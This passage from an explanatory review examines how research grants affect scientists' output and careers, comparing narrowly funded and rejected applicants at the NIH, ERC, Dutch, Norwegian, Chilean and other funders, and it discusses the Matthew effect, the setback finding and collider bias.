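Rejected applicants may have replaced the NIH grant with other funding, so one extra paper for $1.7 million need not mean that money does little for a laboratory. In a simple model by Jacob and Lefgren, many funders all want to put each dollar where it will yield the most research, and all know how good each researcher is. If the NIH turns down a strong applicant, an extra dollar yields more research in her laboratory than in that of the rival who has just won, so another funder will want to support her. Losing one particular grant therefore does a researcher almost no harm, even if she couldn't work without money.

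Real funders differ in their aims and in what they know. The NIH may care about a subfield that nobody else supports, or its reviewers may see promise that other funders miss. In either case, its rejected applicants will struggle to replace the grant. Rejected applicants can also join a colleague who has funding. On this model, the F32's larger proportional effect would make sense if new PhDs have fewer colleagues and funders to turn to, though the study did not test that.

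Jacob and Lefgren tested replacement in two other ways. They first looked at grants from the National Science Foundation (NSF), another large government funder. Winning an R01 reduced a researcher's NSF funding by about $22,000. This suggests some replacement, but the reduction is barely 1 per cent of an average R01. The NSF is only one of many possible sources, so total replacement could be much larger.

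Jacob and Lefgren next read the acknowledgements of 840 papers connected with 517 R01 applications, published three to five years after the researchers applied. Among unsuccessful applicants, 82 per cent of papers listed a funding source, and winning an R01 made almost no difference to that share. Unsuccessful applicants' papers listed 2.3 sources on average, and successful applicants' papers listed about 0.25 more, a difference within the margin of error. They suggest that co-authors, smaller funders and universities insure researchers against losing any one grant.

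This evidence is consistent with other funders replacing the lost NIH money, but it supports that explanation only weakly. It comes from the acknowledgements in published papers, so it leaves out projects that ended for lack of money. Acknowledgements also list funders without amounts, so a small foundation grant counts as much as an R01. The biggest difficulty for the explanation is that rejected applicants' papers were only 4 percentage points more likely than funded applicants' papers to mention money from outside the NIH, with a standard error of 5. If other funders had replaced the lost grants, that gap should have been clearer. A more modest reading is that most biomedical papers have several funders anyway, so losing one seldom prevents a paper.

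In interviews for *Scientific Talent Leaks Out of Funding Gaps* (2024), every NIH investigator said that there were few or no good substitutes for an R01. Some universities count the renewal of an R01 as a criterion for tenure. The interviews and the publication counts may both be right if a laboratory that loses its R01 keeps publishing for five years on smaller grants and colleagues' budgets while its head worries about how long that can last. The gap between funded and rejected applicants could also shrink because a narrow rejection may motivate some applicants, a possibility that Wang, Jones and Wang have studied.

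### From researchers to research areas

When rejected applicants find replacement funding, comparing them with funded applicants can hide the effect of NIH grants on a research area's total output. Suppose an area has two laboratories, each of which would publish 14 papers without outside money and 17 with it. The NIH has one grant to give, and a foundation gives another to whichever laboratory the NIH rejects. Both laboratories publish 17 papers, so comparing them shows no effect of NIH funding. But if the NIH withdrew its grant, only one laboratory would be funded, and the area's output would fall from 34 papers to 31.

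In *Public R&D Investments and Private-sector Patenting* (2019), Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing research areas instead of people. They defined an area as one disease studied with one set of scientific methods, such as cancer research on how cells signal to each other. These areas are easy to identify because the NIH assigns each application to an institute, which usually covers a disease or part of the body, and to a review panel, which covers a branch of science.

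The same structure also makes the amount of money an area gets depend partly on luck. Azoulay and colleagues explain in an earlier version (2015) that a cell-signalling application to the cancer institute competes with cancer applications that other panels ranked. Two areas can therefore submit the same number of equally good applications and get different amounts, depending on what else the institute received that year.

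Azoulay and colleagues isolated this luck by looking at applications in a narrow window around each institute's payline. If chance decides who wins within the window, about half of an area's applications there should succeed. For example, if cell signalling has eight applications in the cancer institute's window and six win $1.5 million each, that is two more than the expected four, a windfall of $3 million. The researchers used these windfalls to predict each area's total NIH funding, then estimated how that funding affected patents by drug and biotechnology companies. They also controlled for lasting differences between areas and for changes over time in each disease and each branch of science, so that a general boom in cancer research would not be mistaken for an effect of the grants.

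The study traced grants to the papers they produced, and those papers to the company patents that cited them, sometimes decades later and for a different disease. But citations alone can't show whether public money added to private invention or replaced research that companies would have paid for. So the study also counted patents closely related to an area's research, whether or not they cited any of it. On this broader count, an extra $10 million of NIH funding led to 2.7 more private patents, or roughly one for every two or three grants. Half of the resulting patents were for diseases other than the one the grant was meant for.

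These results are compatible with the small R01 effect. Patents by companies are a different outcome from papers by applicants, and an area's total includes benefits that a comparison of individuals misses or counts against the grant. If a winner shares equipment or ideas with a near miss, the near miss publishes more and the measured gap between them narrows, even though the area as a whole has gained. But extra funding in one area may draw companies or scientists away from another, so the gain to medicine as a whole could be smaller than 2.7 patents.

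One study of whole universities associated each extra $1 million of federal research money with 10 more articles. Győrffy and colleagues compare this with Jacob and Lefgren's R01 estimate, which works out at about 0.7 papers per $1 million. The two studies also differ in method, so colleagues and replacement funding can't explain all of the fourteenfold gap. *The Effects of Research & Development Funding on Scientific Productivity*, a study of academic chemistry, traces differences among earlier approaches to differing views of the right unit to measure. The right unit depends on the decision. An official choosing between two applicants needs to know how much more the winner will do with the grant than without it. A legislature setting the NIH's budget needs to know the effect on research as a whole, which near-miss comparisons of individuals may badly understate.

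### Money for applications beyond the payline

In 2009 the US government gave the NIH an unexpected $10.4 billion as part of its economic stimulus. Most of this went to outside researchers, and part of it paid for applications that reviewers had rated well but that had missed the payline. The NIH funded 3,869 such projects for $1.41 billion in the 2009 budget year, and another 628 the year after.

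Park, Lee and Kim (2014), in *Project Selection in NIH*, compared these rescued projects with those the NIH had funded from its regular budget. Per dollar, the rescued projects' publications had about 14 per cent less citation impact. Rescued R01s also produced 19 per cent fewer publications per dollar, though across all grant types the number did not differ. Rescued projects were less likely to lead to a paper in the most-cited 5 per cent, but no more likely to produce nothing. Most of the gap disappeared once the analysis controlled for team size, recent grant money and the institution's record of winning grants.

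Every applicant in this comparison was funded, so it can't show the effect of funding. The regular winners may have been stronger to begin with. Haste may also have contributed, since the NIH had to spend the stimulus money within two years. The results are still useful to a funder deciding whether to expand, because they show that the next set of applications produced somewhat less per dollar, with no increase in outright failures. The stimulus also complicates near-miss comparisons that use those years, because it funded thousands of applicants who had been rejected.

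Output also declines as scores worsen among the NIH's ordinary grants. *Does peer review choose the best science?* analysed grants awarded from 1980 to 2008 and found that a score one standard deviation worse was associated with 7 per cent fewer publications, 15 per cent fewer citations and 14 per cent fewer follow-on patents, after adjusting for the researcher's record and institution. Grants near the cutoff are therefore probably less productive than the average NIH grant. This does not mean that funding them has less effect, because the best-scored researchers might have done excellent work with other money.

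After calls to cut the NIH's budget by 40 per cent, a 2025 study looked for drugs connected to grants that a smaller agency would presumably not have funded. *What if the NIH had been 40% smaller?* describes how Clancy and three researchers from the patent study identified these grants by taking the worst-scored 40 per cent from 1980 to 2007. *'Alternative history' shows half of drugs affected by smaller NIH*, in Times Higher Education, reports that 14 of the 557 drugs approved between 2000 and 2023 had a patent that directly acknowledged one of these grants, while 286 drugs, or 51 per cent, were linked by citation to research that the grants had supported. The drugs linked to these grants were no less valuable than the others.

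The study shows that low-ranked grants contributed to important medicines, which is a good reason to doubt that the NIH could cut them without harm. It doesn't estimate how many drugs would have been lost without these grants. A company may cite a paper that made little difference to its drug, and some of the researchers would have found other funding or published the same result a few years later.

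## Results at other funders' cutoffs

An NIH grant added about one paper over five years, perhaps because rejected applicants found other money. Researchers have also compared funded and narrowly rejected applicants at other funders, including some in countries with few other sources of funding. The grants range from $500 to more than €1 million, and some of the studies measure later funding, careers or company growth as well as papers.

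### Winning one grant and then the next

In 1968 the sociologist Robert Merton described a "Matthew effect" in science, in which early success makes later success more likely. The effect is hard to demonstrate because scientists who keep winning may simply be better. Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt (2018), in *The Matthew effect in science funding*, tested for it at the cutoff for the Veni, a €250,000 grant for recent PhDs from NWO, the Dutch research council. Every Veni winner had a better score than every loser, so the design is sharp. They mainly compared the two lowest-ranked winners with the two highest-ranked losers. Researchers have since re-examined the Matthew effect across 14 programmes.

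Of the narrow winners, 26 per cent later won a Vidi, the council's mid-career grant of up to €800,000, compared with 10 per cent of the near misses. Neighbouring groups elsewhere in the ranking did not differ in this way, which suggests that the grant, not ability, caused the gap. Over eight years, not counting the Veni itself, the narrow winners received more than twice as much money from four later competitions as the near misses, a difference of about €180,000. They were also more likely to be full professors 10 to 16 years after applying (28 per cent against 19).

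Neither publications nor citations jumped at the cutoff, so winners did not seem to get ahead by publishing more. They got ahead partly because many near misses stopped competing. 40 per cent of near misses applied for a Vidi, compared with 59 per cent of narrow winners. Most of the near misses who didn't apply had stayed in academia and in the country.

These figures imply that 25 per cent of the near misses who applied for a Vidi won one, compared with 44 per cent of the narrow winners who applied. If the narrow winners had applied as often as they did but succeeded at the near misses' rate, about 15 per cent of all narrow winners would have won. Extra applications therefore account for roughly 5 of the 16 percentage points. This split is rough because people who choose to apply again may differ from those who don't. The rest could be because reviewers gave credit for the earlier award,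 or because the Veni gave winners time to write a better proposal. Bol and colleagues suggest telling near misses how close they came, as a cheap remedy for the drop in applications.

Ghirelli, Havari and colleagues (2023), in *The Long-Term Causal Effects of Winning an ERC Grant*, looked for the same effect at the European Research Council (ERC), which runs Europe's largest competitive grant scheme. They studied 6,777 applicants from 2007 to 2013 who reached the final round, where the ERC awarded grants strictly by rank. They gave each panel and year its own baseline, as Fort and colleagues recommend. In the nine years after applying, narrow winners' papers acknowledged more EU grants than near misses' papers. Ghirelli and colleagues call this a Matthew effect, although the ERC grant itself would produce a difference of one grant.

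The total number of grants acknowledged, from any source, did not differ significantly between funded and rejected applicants. Ghirelli and colleagues conclude that rejected applicants made up the loss with national, regional or university money. This test is weak. When they ran the same calculation on grants acknowledged before the application, the margin of error was about four grants for senior researchers and two for junior ones, so it could easily miss the one-grant gap that losing the ERC award would create. It also ignores the size of the grants.

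### Effects on papers

Ghirelli and colleagues found no significant jump at the ERC cutoff in publications, papers in top journals or citations for either Starting Grants (for junior researchers) or Advanced Grants (for senior ones). Of the many fields they tested separately, only physics showed a gain in output, and only for Starting Grants.

The lack of a significant effect is only weak evidence that the grants made no difference, especially for senior researchers. In the check on publications before the application, the margin of error was about 30 papers for Advanced Grants and 4.5 for Starting Grants. The study dropped 720 rejected applications from people who later won, which should have made the grants look more effective because those people were probably among the strongest near misses.

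Ghirelli and colleagues also compared changes in output between winners and the better-ranked losers. Nine years after applying, the top-ranked winners had pulled ahead of the losers in publications and citations, while winners close to the cutoff had not. The groups' output had followed similar trends before the application, which makes an effect of the grant more plausible. But reviewers may have given the top ranks to people whose best work was about to appear. If the grants did cause the gain, most of the programme's effect would not show up in a comparison of applicants near the cutoff.

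The Norwegian estimates are larger but sensitive to how they are calculated. Adda and colleagues counted articles published two to four years after an application. Their preferred estimate is that a grant added 5.1 articles, a rise of 57 per cent on the unfunded applicants' average of 9.1. That estimate falls to 1.2 articles when each application year has its own baseline. Grants had no clear effect on patents except in technology, where they added about 0.5 patents, weighted by citations, to an average of 0.18 among unfunded applicants.

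In *The Impact of National Research Funds*, Benavente, Crespi and colleagues (2012) studied FONDECYT, a Chilean government fund that was then practically the only national source of money for scientific research. They compared 886 funded researchers with 2,257 unfunded ones who had applied between 1988 and 1997, and counted each person's articles in an international index over six years. Treating the cutoff as sharp, they estimated that a grant added 1.9 articles (95 per cent interval 0.9 to 2.8). Unfunded applicants averaged 3.1 articles.

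Officials passed over some well-ranked projects and funded some worse-ranked ones, so the cutoff was not sharp. Allowing for this raises the estimate to 4.3 articles, with an interval from 1.2 to 7.4. This estimate depends heavily on the window, rising from 3.0 when every applicant is included to 6.3 when only those closest to the cutoff are. Benavente and colleagues emphasise the lower estimate, which treats the cutoff as sharp, as the conservative one. The grants probably increased the number of indexed articles, but the size of the increase is uncertain.

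The choice of sample adds to this uncertainty. The study leaves out rejected applicants who won a FONDECYT grant at any time up to 2002, and winners who won again within six years. These exclusions remove strong researchers from both groups, so the biases partly cancel. But for most rejected applicants the exclusion covers a longer period than it does for winners, which would tend to exaggerate the effect of funding. FONDECYT also required proof that researchers had submitted their results to an indexed journal before it would close a project, so some of the extra articles may be work that would otherwise have appeared in non-indexed journals.

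The Chilean grants did not detectably raise citations per article. That average exists only for researchers with at least one indexed article, about 40 per cent of the sample. If the grants helped weaker researchers publish their first indexed article, the funded group's average could fall without anyone's work getting worse.

### A year's salary after the Soviet collapse

When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, public funding for its science nearly disappeared, and some scientists went unpaid for periods. In 1993 a foundation set up by the financier George Soros offered $500, about a year's salary, to basic scientists who had published at least three articles in leading journals since 1988. More than 26,000 received it.

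The programme had no review scores, so Ganguli (2011), in *Saving Soviet Science*, used the publication rule, which required three articles from 1988 onwards. A physicist with two articles in 1992 and one in 1988 was eligible, but a physicist with two in 1992 and one in 1987 was not. The running variable is the year of the scientist's first qualifying article, and nobody could change that year after hearing about the programme.

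Being on the eligible side of the 1988 cutoff raised the share of scientists with a grant by only 13 percentage points, partly because many eligible scientists never applied. Ganguli divides the difference in output at the cutoff by this 13-point difference and estimates that a grant added 1.9 articles between 1994 and 1997 (interval 1.2 to 2.6). This more than doubled output, since scientists who just missed eligibility averaged 1.7 articles. A grant also raised the chance of publishing anything between 1998 and 2002 by 41 percentage points (interval 7 to 74), from a base of about 50 per cent. Ganguli roughly calculates that the foundation paid about $100 per extra article.

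Because the first stage is so small, mistakes in the records can greatly distort the estimated effect. The original applications no longer exist, and Ganguli had to match lists of recipients to authors by name. Failed matches would make the first stage look smaller than it was and the effect of the grant look correspondingly larger. The confidence intervals may also be too narrow, since the running variable takes only nine values. The published version, Ganguli (2017), again reports that the grants more than doubled publications at the margin, kept scientists in research and had lasting effects.

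### Small firms and start-ups

Many fellowships are meant more to establish people in a field than to add to their publications. Studies of young companies are a useful parallel because they test whether early support helped the companies survive and attract other backers.

The US Department of Energy ranks small firms that apply for research awards under the Small Business Innovation Research scheme. According to Howell's slides for the National Academies, a Phase 1 award of $150,000 pays for early testing, and winners can then apply for a Phase 2 award of $1 million to demonstrate the technology. The data, described in Department of Energy (2019), cover applications from 1995 to 2013 to two of the department's programmes, one for fossil energy and one for energy efficiency and renewables.

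*Financing Constraints as Barriers to Innovation* (Howell, 2014) found that a Phase 1 award raised a firm's chance of later getting venture capital from 10 to 19 per cent. The published version, *Financing Innovation* (Howell, 2017), also reports large gains in patents and revenue. Howell doubts that the award worked by certifying a firm's quality to investors. If Howell is right, the mechanism differs from the one Bol and colleagues suspect among Dutch scientists, whose earlier awards were visible to later reviewers.

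Start-up accelerators resemble fellowships more closely, because they combine money with training. *The Effects of Business Accelerators on Venture Performance* (Gonzalez-Uribe and Leatherbee, 2018) studied Start-Up Chile, which gives young companies cash and shared office space, and some of them business schooling too. It found no evidence that the cash and space alone improved performance. Companies that also received the schooling did better than those that narrowly missed selection for it.

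### The estimates side by side

In the table, round brackets after an estimate contain either its 95 per cent interval or p, the probability of a gap at least that large if the grant had no effect.

| Study and programme | Design | Sample | Outcome | Estimated effect at the cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bol and colleagues, Dutch early-career grants | Sharp | Recent PhDs within two ranks of the cutoff | Winning a mid-career grant | From 10% to 26% (p < 0.001) |
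| | | | Later funding over eight years | €180,000 more (p < 0.01) |
| | | | Publications and citations | No jump |
| Adda and colleagues, Research Council of Norway | Fuzzy | 6,665 researchers in all | Articles in years two to four | 5.1 more (1.2 to 9.1); with a baseline for each year, 1.2 more (−2.5 to 5.0) |
| Benavente and colleagues, Chilean research fund | Analysed as sharp and as fuzzy | 3,143 researchers | Indexed articles in six years | Sharp: 1.9 more (0.9 to 2.8); fuzzy: 4.3 more (1.2 to 7.4) |
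| Ghirelli and colleagues, ERC grants | Sharp | 6,777 applicants | Publications and citations over nine years | No significant difference |
| Ganguli, emergency grants to Soviet scientists | Fuzzy | 2,602 scientists | Articles, 1994 to 1997 | 1.9 more (1.2 to 2.6) |
| | | | Publishing anything, 1998 to 2002 | 41 points more likely (7 to 74) |
| Howell, US energy awards, Phase 1 | Cutoff in ranks | Small firms applying 1995 to 2013 | Later venture capital | From 10% to 19% |
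| Gonzalez-Uribe and Leatherbee, Start-Up Chile | Two cutoffs, for entry and for schooling | Young companies | Company performance | No evidence of an effect from cash and space alone; a gain with schooling |

### Why the effects differ

These programmes differ in so many ways that comparing one row with another can't show what makes a grant effective. Comparisons within a single study are more informative, and they show most clearly that the choice of outcome matters. The Dutch Veni grants raised later funding and promotion without any visible change in publications, so an evaluator who counted only papers would have judged them ineffective.

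Later funding is also an ambiguous measure of success. If the budget for mid-career grants is fixed, each extra grant to a narrow winner leaves one fewer for other scientists. The Veni clearly helped its holders' careers, but that doesn't show that Dutch science gained. Papers and patents are closer to what a research funder wants from its grants.

Several of the studies suggest that grants have larger effects where applicants have little other funding. The large effects in Chile and the former Soviet Union fit this idea, as do the weak ones at the NIH and the ERC. The Dutch result does not fit well, because the scheme that includes the Veni is the main source of funding for young Dutch scientists, yet their publications did not jump at the cutoff. Adda and colleagues and Benavente and colleagues both argue that their applicants had few other sources of funding, but neither study measured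 this.

Ganguli tested the idea indirectly by separating Moscow, where scientists had more sources of support, from everywhere else. Outside Moscow, a grant raised the chance of publishing anything between 1994 and 1997 by 38 percentage points. In Moscow, the estimate was negative and very imprecise. The gain in articles over those years was similar in both places, at 2.0 and 1.7. Moscow also had higher living costs and better jobs outside science, so the comparison can't isolate the role of other funding. Howell provides more direct support, finding larger effects among firms short of finance.

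*The effects of an early career international mobility grant on scientific performance* studied a Dutch grant for postdoctoral researchers to work abroad. Rejected applicants were as likely as winners to stay in academia, which suggests they found another way to start a career. Ghirelli and colleagues cite a similar Swiss study, by Baruffaldi, Marino and Visentin, that found no significant effect on the number of papers or career progress.

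The results vary less consistently with career stage. In Norway, a grant added an estimated 6.0 articles for researchers who had first published at least ten years earlier and 3.5 for the rest, a difference of 2.5 with an interval from 0.1 to 4.9. That estimate comes from the analysis without separate baselines for each year, and Adda and colleagues warn that younger researchers may receive different kinds of grant, such as training grants, that take longer to produce papers. At the ERC, neither junior nor senior researchers showed a clear gain at the cutoff. These studies give little evidence that early-career grants add the most papers, though only the Dutch study followed winners long enough to record who became a professor.

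Grant size alone explains even less. A $500 grant doubled the output of Soviet scientists, while ERC Starting Grants of up to €1.5 million had no detectable effect near the cutoff. This comparison depends partly on what $500 could buy in Russia in 1993. Benavente and colleagues suggest that Chile's grants of around $50,000 were large enough to increase the number of papers but too small to pay for better ones. This is conjecture, since they did not compare grants of different sizes.

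Howell could compare two sizes of award within one scheme. According to NBER's *Mechanisms and Impacts of Innovation Policy*, a summary of her research, the $1 million Phase 2 awards had no measurable effect beyond a small increase in citation-weighted patents. But every Phase 2 applicant had already won a Phase 1 award, and almost 40 per cent of Phase 1 winners did not apply for Phase 2. Howell found signs that the most promising firms tended not to apply (adverse selection).

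*The causal effects of R&D grants* describes the European Union's SME Instrument, a scheme for small firms, as modelled on the American one, but its grants produced the opposite pattern. According to Adda and colleagues' summary, the early-stage grants had no effect, while the later-stage grants raised citation-weighted patents by 15 to 31 per cent.

The effect of funding can also depend on how freely applicants may choose what to propose. *Opening Up Military Innovation* compared two kinds of US Air Force award to small firms. Awards that let firms propose any useful technology increased later venture capital, defence contracts and patents, but awards for technologies the Air Force specified did not. The open competitions also attracted younger firms and newcomers, so the difference may come partly from who applied. In Norway, open calls had a larger effect than targeted ones on publications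 weighted by journal influence, but not clearly on the number of articles. Adda and colleagues also cite a Dutch study of technology grants in which grants on set themes increased publications and open grants had no effect.

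## What rejected applicants do next

After a rejection, some applicants revise the proposal and reapply, some find other money and some leave research. These responses are part of the counterfactual, but they can bias the estimate when an evaluator studies only the applicants who reapplied.

A well-known study compared funded and narrowly rejected NIH applicants and concluded that an early rejection improves the later work of scientists who persevere. A replication at six other funders found a similar pattern but suggests that it results from which rejected applicants choose to reapply.

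### Trying again or leaving

Most new applicants with a reasonable score resubmit after a rejection. Doyle, Baiocchi and Kiernan (2021), in *Downstream funding success of early career researchers for resubmitted versus new applications*, studied 11,808 medical school researchers in the US whose first R01 application had failed. Of those whose proposal the panel had discussed, 81 per cent resubmitted it, compared with 41 per cent of those whose proposal was set aside without discussion. Among the discussed proposals, applicants resubmitted 92 per cent of the best-scored quarter and 68 per cent of the worst-scored quarter.

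These shares overstate how many people persist, because the study left out anyone who never applied to the NIH again. Doyle and colleagues cite NIH figures showing that, across all career stages, about half of researchers don't resubmit a rejected R01.

Applicants who resubmitted were much more likely to win an R01 later than similar applicants who sent the NIH a new application instead. Doyle and colleagues matched the two groups on about 20 recorded traits, such as review score, age and earlier NIH funding. Among applicants whose proposals the panel had discussed, those who resubmitted had 4.2 times the odds of winning any R01 within three years. The study's model puts their chance at about 67 per cent, compared with 33 per cent for those who sent a new application. For applicants whose proposals the panel had not discussed, the chances were about 46 and 23 per cent.

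Revising a proposal probably doesn't double an applicant's chances, though. The "new application" could be for a smaller type of grant, so the comparison group includes people who may have stopped seeking an R01. Anyone who sent in both a revision and a new proposal counted as resubmitting, which gave that group more attempts. NIH staff or mentors may also have steered the more promising applicants towards resubmission. Doyle and colleagues calculate that a hidden trait could explain away their result only if it more than doubled the odds of resubmitting and predicted success almost perfectly. That calculation addresses the possible steering of promising applicants, but not the two problems with how the study defined its groups.

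Some researchers who win grants also drop out. Haggerty and Fenton (2018), in *Outcomes of early NIH-funded investigators*, followed 1,496 researchers who won their first R01 or equivalent grant from the NIH's allergy and infectious disease institute between 2003 and 2010. By 2016, 43 per cent had failed to win another. An evaluator therefore can't attribute every exit among near misses to rejection. The relevant number is the difference between the exit rates of near misses and narrow winners.

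### Near misses who stayed

*Early-career setback and future career impact* (Wang, Jones and Wang, 2019) compared narrowly funded and narrowly rejected researchers who had first applied to the NIH within the previous three years. The sample included 561 narrow winners and 623 near misses, whose R01 applications from 1990 to 2005 scored within five points of the cutoff. Before the decision, the two groups did not differ significantly on any of 11 traits, including earlier publications, citations and the standing of their institutions.

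Narrow rejection drove some researchers out of the NIH system. Wang and colleagues counted a researcher as active if she later applied for or received NIH money. In the year after the decision, the share who were active was 11.2 percentage points lower among near misses than among narrow winners. The gap was 11.8 points in the seventh year and then narrowed. Using a fuzzy regression discontinuity design, they estimated that a near miss carried an added 12.6 per cent chance of disappearing from the NIH system over ten years.

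Among applicants who stayed active, the near misses published about as many papers per person over ten years as the narrow winners, but the near misses' papers were cited more. In the first five years, 16.1 per cent of the near misses' papers were "hits", meaning that they were among the 5 per cent most cited in their field and year, compared with 13.3 per cent of the narrow winners'. The near misses' papers averaged 32.3 citations each, against 27.0 for the narrow winners'. A similar gap appeared in years six to ten, and the near misses' papers were also more likely to report clinical trials or be cited by them.

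The near misses did this with less money, receiving $0.29 million less per person from the NIH than the winners in the first five years, though the difference disappeared in the next five. The early gap was much smaller than an average R01, which was worth $1.3 million, so many near misses presumably won a grant on a later attempt. They also received less from the National Science Foundation at first, and no more from other funders than the winners did, so replacement funding doesn't explain the result, at least for this group.

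Wang and colleagues considered two explanations. Rejection might have screened out weaker or less determined researchers, or it might have improved those who remained by teaching them something or prompting them to work harder. They concluded that screening may play a part but can't explain the whole gap, so rejection itself appears to improve the work of those who persevere.

Their statistical case is weaker than some of the figures suggest. In the comparisons of hit rates, chance would produce such a gap less than one time in a thousand, but these comparisons count individual papers, and papers by the same person tend to succeed or fail together. In the fuzzy design, a near miss raised the probability that a paper was a hit by 6.1 percentage points and added 9.7 citations per paper. Chance would produce results that large about 4 or 5 per cent of the time.

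The fuzzy design also can't remove the screening problem. It makes applicants on either side of the cutoff comparable at the time of the decision, but Wang and colleagues applied it to the people who remained active, and the decision had already influenced who remained.

Wang and colleagues therefore tested screening separately, using what they call a conservative removal procedure. More narrow winners than near misses had stayed active, so they deleted winners until the same share of each group remained. They deleted the winners with the fewest hits and the most other papers, which raised the remaining winners' hit rate as much as possible. The near misses' odds of a hit were still 1.17 times those of the remaining winners. They also found no difference in earlier record between the near misses and the winners who had stayed active, and got the same result when they redefined "active" as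 still publishing.

*Funding Landscape of Early-Career Scientists* (2026), a paper from an advisory committee of the American Geophysical Union, repeats this finding alongside the Dutch evidence that early winners later receive more money.

### The replication at six funders

Traag, Brady and colleagues (2025), in *The Matthew effect and early-career setbacks in research funding*, tested both claims on the same data. The data covered 109,624 applications to 14 programmes run by six funders: three in Canada and one each in Austria, Luxembourg and the UK. The Research on Research Institute, a partnership of funders and universities, released the study as a working paper in June 2025. The journal eLife then published it as a reviewed preprint, with the referees' comments alongside. eLife's *Meta-Research* collection lists it with the ratings "important" and "convincing". The authors have not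 revised it since the reviews.

In most of the programmes, panels discussed the scores before deciding, so there was no strict cutoff and the researchers estimated one. For each funding round, they fitted a curve relating an application's score to its chance of success and used it to find the score that divided likely winners from likely losers. They then took the five funded and five unfunded applications closest to that score.

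This is looser than an ordinary fuzzy design, because Traag and colleagues compared funded with unfunded people directly, not applicants on either side of the cutoff. If a panel chose between two applicants with similar scores because one had a better interview or a more fashionable topic, that advantage could help the same person win again later. However, the two groups looked nearly identical in age, year of PhD, earlier publications and earlier citations, which makes a large bias less likely.

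Among all applicants, 26 per cent of those who won early-career funding later won a larger or more senior grant from the same funder, compared with 15 per cent of those who did not. Among the 1,699 applicants near the estimated cutoffs, the figures were 20 and 18 per cent, a gap of about 3 points before rounding. Most of the raw 11-point gap therefore reflects differences between the applicants. The estimated probability that early funding gave no advantage is roughly 9 per cent.

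The average gap was small, but gaps varied widely between funders. In Luxembourg, 46 per cent of narrow winners won again, compared with 14 per cent of near misses. But at Canada's national health research funder, 38 per cent of narrow winners won later grants, compared with 50 per cent of near misses. Most of the other gaps were too small to distinguish from chance. The 16-point Dutch gap in later grants looks unusually large beside these.

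To get stronger evidence of a Matthew effect, Traag and colleagues fitted a statistical model to all the applications. The model assumes that each researcher has an unobserved level of quality, which affects whether she applies, how reviewers score her and how often other scientists cite her. Winning a grant can also affect all three. They estimated that a funded applicant of average quality had a 36 per cent chance of applying again within five years, compared with 29 per cent for an unfunded one. Earlier funding did not raise later review scores. It may have lowered them slightly, but that result depended on the funder and the model's assumptions.

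Traag and colleagues conclude that early winners get more later grants mainly because they apply more often, and that reviewers do not favour them. Early winners applied more often at every funder the team could analyse separately except one in British Columbia, where the difference was close to zero. The pattern also held when the team varied how closely their model tied quality to scores and citations. An eLife reviewer noted that the model leaves out other influences, such as a funder moving its money into a new field, which could favour the same people twice.

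The study's biggest limitation is that its data cover only one funder. A near miss who wins a grant from another agency, or moves abroad and succeeds there, looks the same in these data as one who gave up. If near misses are more likely than winners to take their next proposal elsewhere, the study overstates both how often they quit and the size of the Matthew effect.

These results have led to practical suggestions. In RoRI's summary for funders, *Largest study of its kind shows that the ‘Matthew effect’ in science*, Traag recommends telling near misses how close they came, as Bol and colleagues do, and suggests offering them short-term "bridge" money. The Canadian health funder already pays such grants, which may be one reason its near misses did so well. According to FNR's *BACK TO RESEARCH WITH IMPACT*, Luxembourg's national funder has begun giving certificates to applicants whose proposals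 deserved funding but who were turned down for lack of money. Evaluators need to know about these schemes because helping near misses narrows the gap between them and the winners, even if the grants are just as useful as before.

### How a gap can appear without an effect

The replication also found that, among people near the cutoff who reapplied five years later, near misses had published more highly cited papers between the two applications than narrow winners had. Measured relative to the average for papers in the same field and year, the citation score was 6.35 for near misses and 3.90 for narrow winners.

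But when Traag and colleagues looked at everyone near the cutoff, including those who never reapplied, the papers that funded and rejected applicants published after the first decision were cited at nearly the same rate. If rejection improved people's work, some improvement should probably have appeared in this comparison too. They suggest that the gap among reapplicants is collider bias, a false difference created by selecting people on something that both funding and ability affect, in this case whether they reapplied.

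In a hypothetical example, there are 100 narrow winners and 100 near misses. Half the researchers in each group are strong, with an impact of 20, and half are weak, with an impact of 10. The grant decision does not change anyone's impact.

Winners reapply at the same rate whether their work is going well or badly, and 20 strong and 20 weak winners reapply. Rejection discourages near misses, so most reapply only if their work is going well, and 30 strong and 5 weak near misses reapply.

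| | Narrow winners | Average impact | Near misses | Average impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reapplied | 20 strong, 20 weak | 15.0 | 30 strong, 5 weak | 18.6 |
| Did not reapply | 30 strong, 30 weak | 15.0 | 20 strong, 45 weak | 13.1 |
| Everyone | 50 strong, 50 weak | 15.0 | 50 strong, 50 weak | 15.0 |

Among reapplicants, near misses outperform winners by 3.6 points because the weak near misses, who would have brought the average back to 15, did not reapply. An evaluator who looks only at reapplicants might wrongly conclude that rejection had strengthened the near misses. Reapplying is called a collider because both the funding decision and the researcher's ability affect it. Restricting the comparison to reapplicants makes funding and ability correlated, even when they are unrelated among all applicants.

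The conservative removal procedure doesn't solve the problem in this example. To equalise the groups, the evaluator would delete the five weakest winners who reapplied. The remaining 20 strong and 15 weak winners average 15.7, still 2.9 points below the near misses.

The procedure would work if rejection only ever stopped people from reapplying. Suppose 20 strong and 15 weak near misses had reapplied, so that rejection had stopped five weak researchers and changed nothing else. The near misses would average 15.7, the same as the winners after the removal, and the false gap would vanish. The procedure fails in the main example because 30 strong near misses reapplied, compared with only 20 strong winners. At least ten strong researchers must have reapplied because they lost, perhaps because they would have had enough money if they had won.

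Whether this undermines the NIH result depends on how often strong applicants reapply after a rejection when they would not have reapplied after a win. Wang and colleagues counted anyone who applied to the NIH at any later time. Biomedical laboratories usually depend on a series of grants, so most strong winners would also have had reason to apply again. The replication's main comparison covered people who reapplied exactly five years later, so differences in when people reapplied could affect it more. The 2019 result may therefore be more reliable than the simple example suggests, but Wang and colleagues' tests can't rule out this kind of selection.

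The replication gives other reasons to doubt that rejection generally makes scientists better. The gap disappeared at every funder when Traag and colleagues used a ten-year interval instead of a five-year one. In the reviews published with *The Matthew effect and early-career setbacks in research funding*, a referee pointed out that even the five-year result seems to come from a single funder, the Austrian Science Fund. Luxembourg's funder reports no sign of a setback effect in its programmes.

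Another referee offered an explanation that doesn't involve selection. Many early-career awards require a new line of research, so winners may spend a few years setting it up before their work attracts citations. This would be a real but temporary effect of the grant.

The replication didn't reanalyse the NIH data, and it used average citation rates because the funders couldn't share data on individual papers. It therefore doesn't show that Wang and colleagues' finding was false for the applicants they studied. The finding that narrowly rejected applicants leave in greater numbers is better supported, because it is based on everyone near the cutoff. The claim that rejection improves those who remain depends on an assumption about who returns, and the evidence from other funders gives little reason to extend it beyond the NIH.

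### Counting everyone who applied

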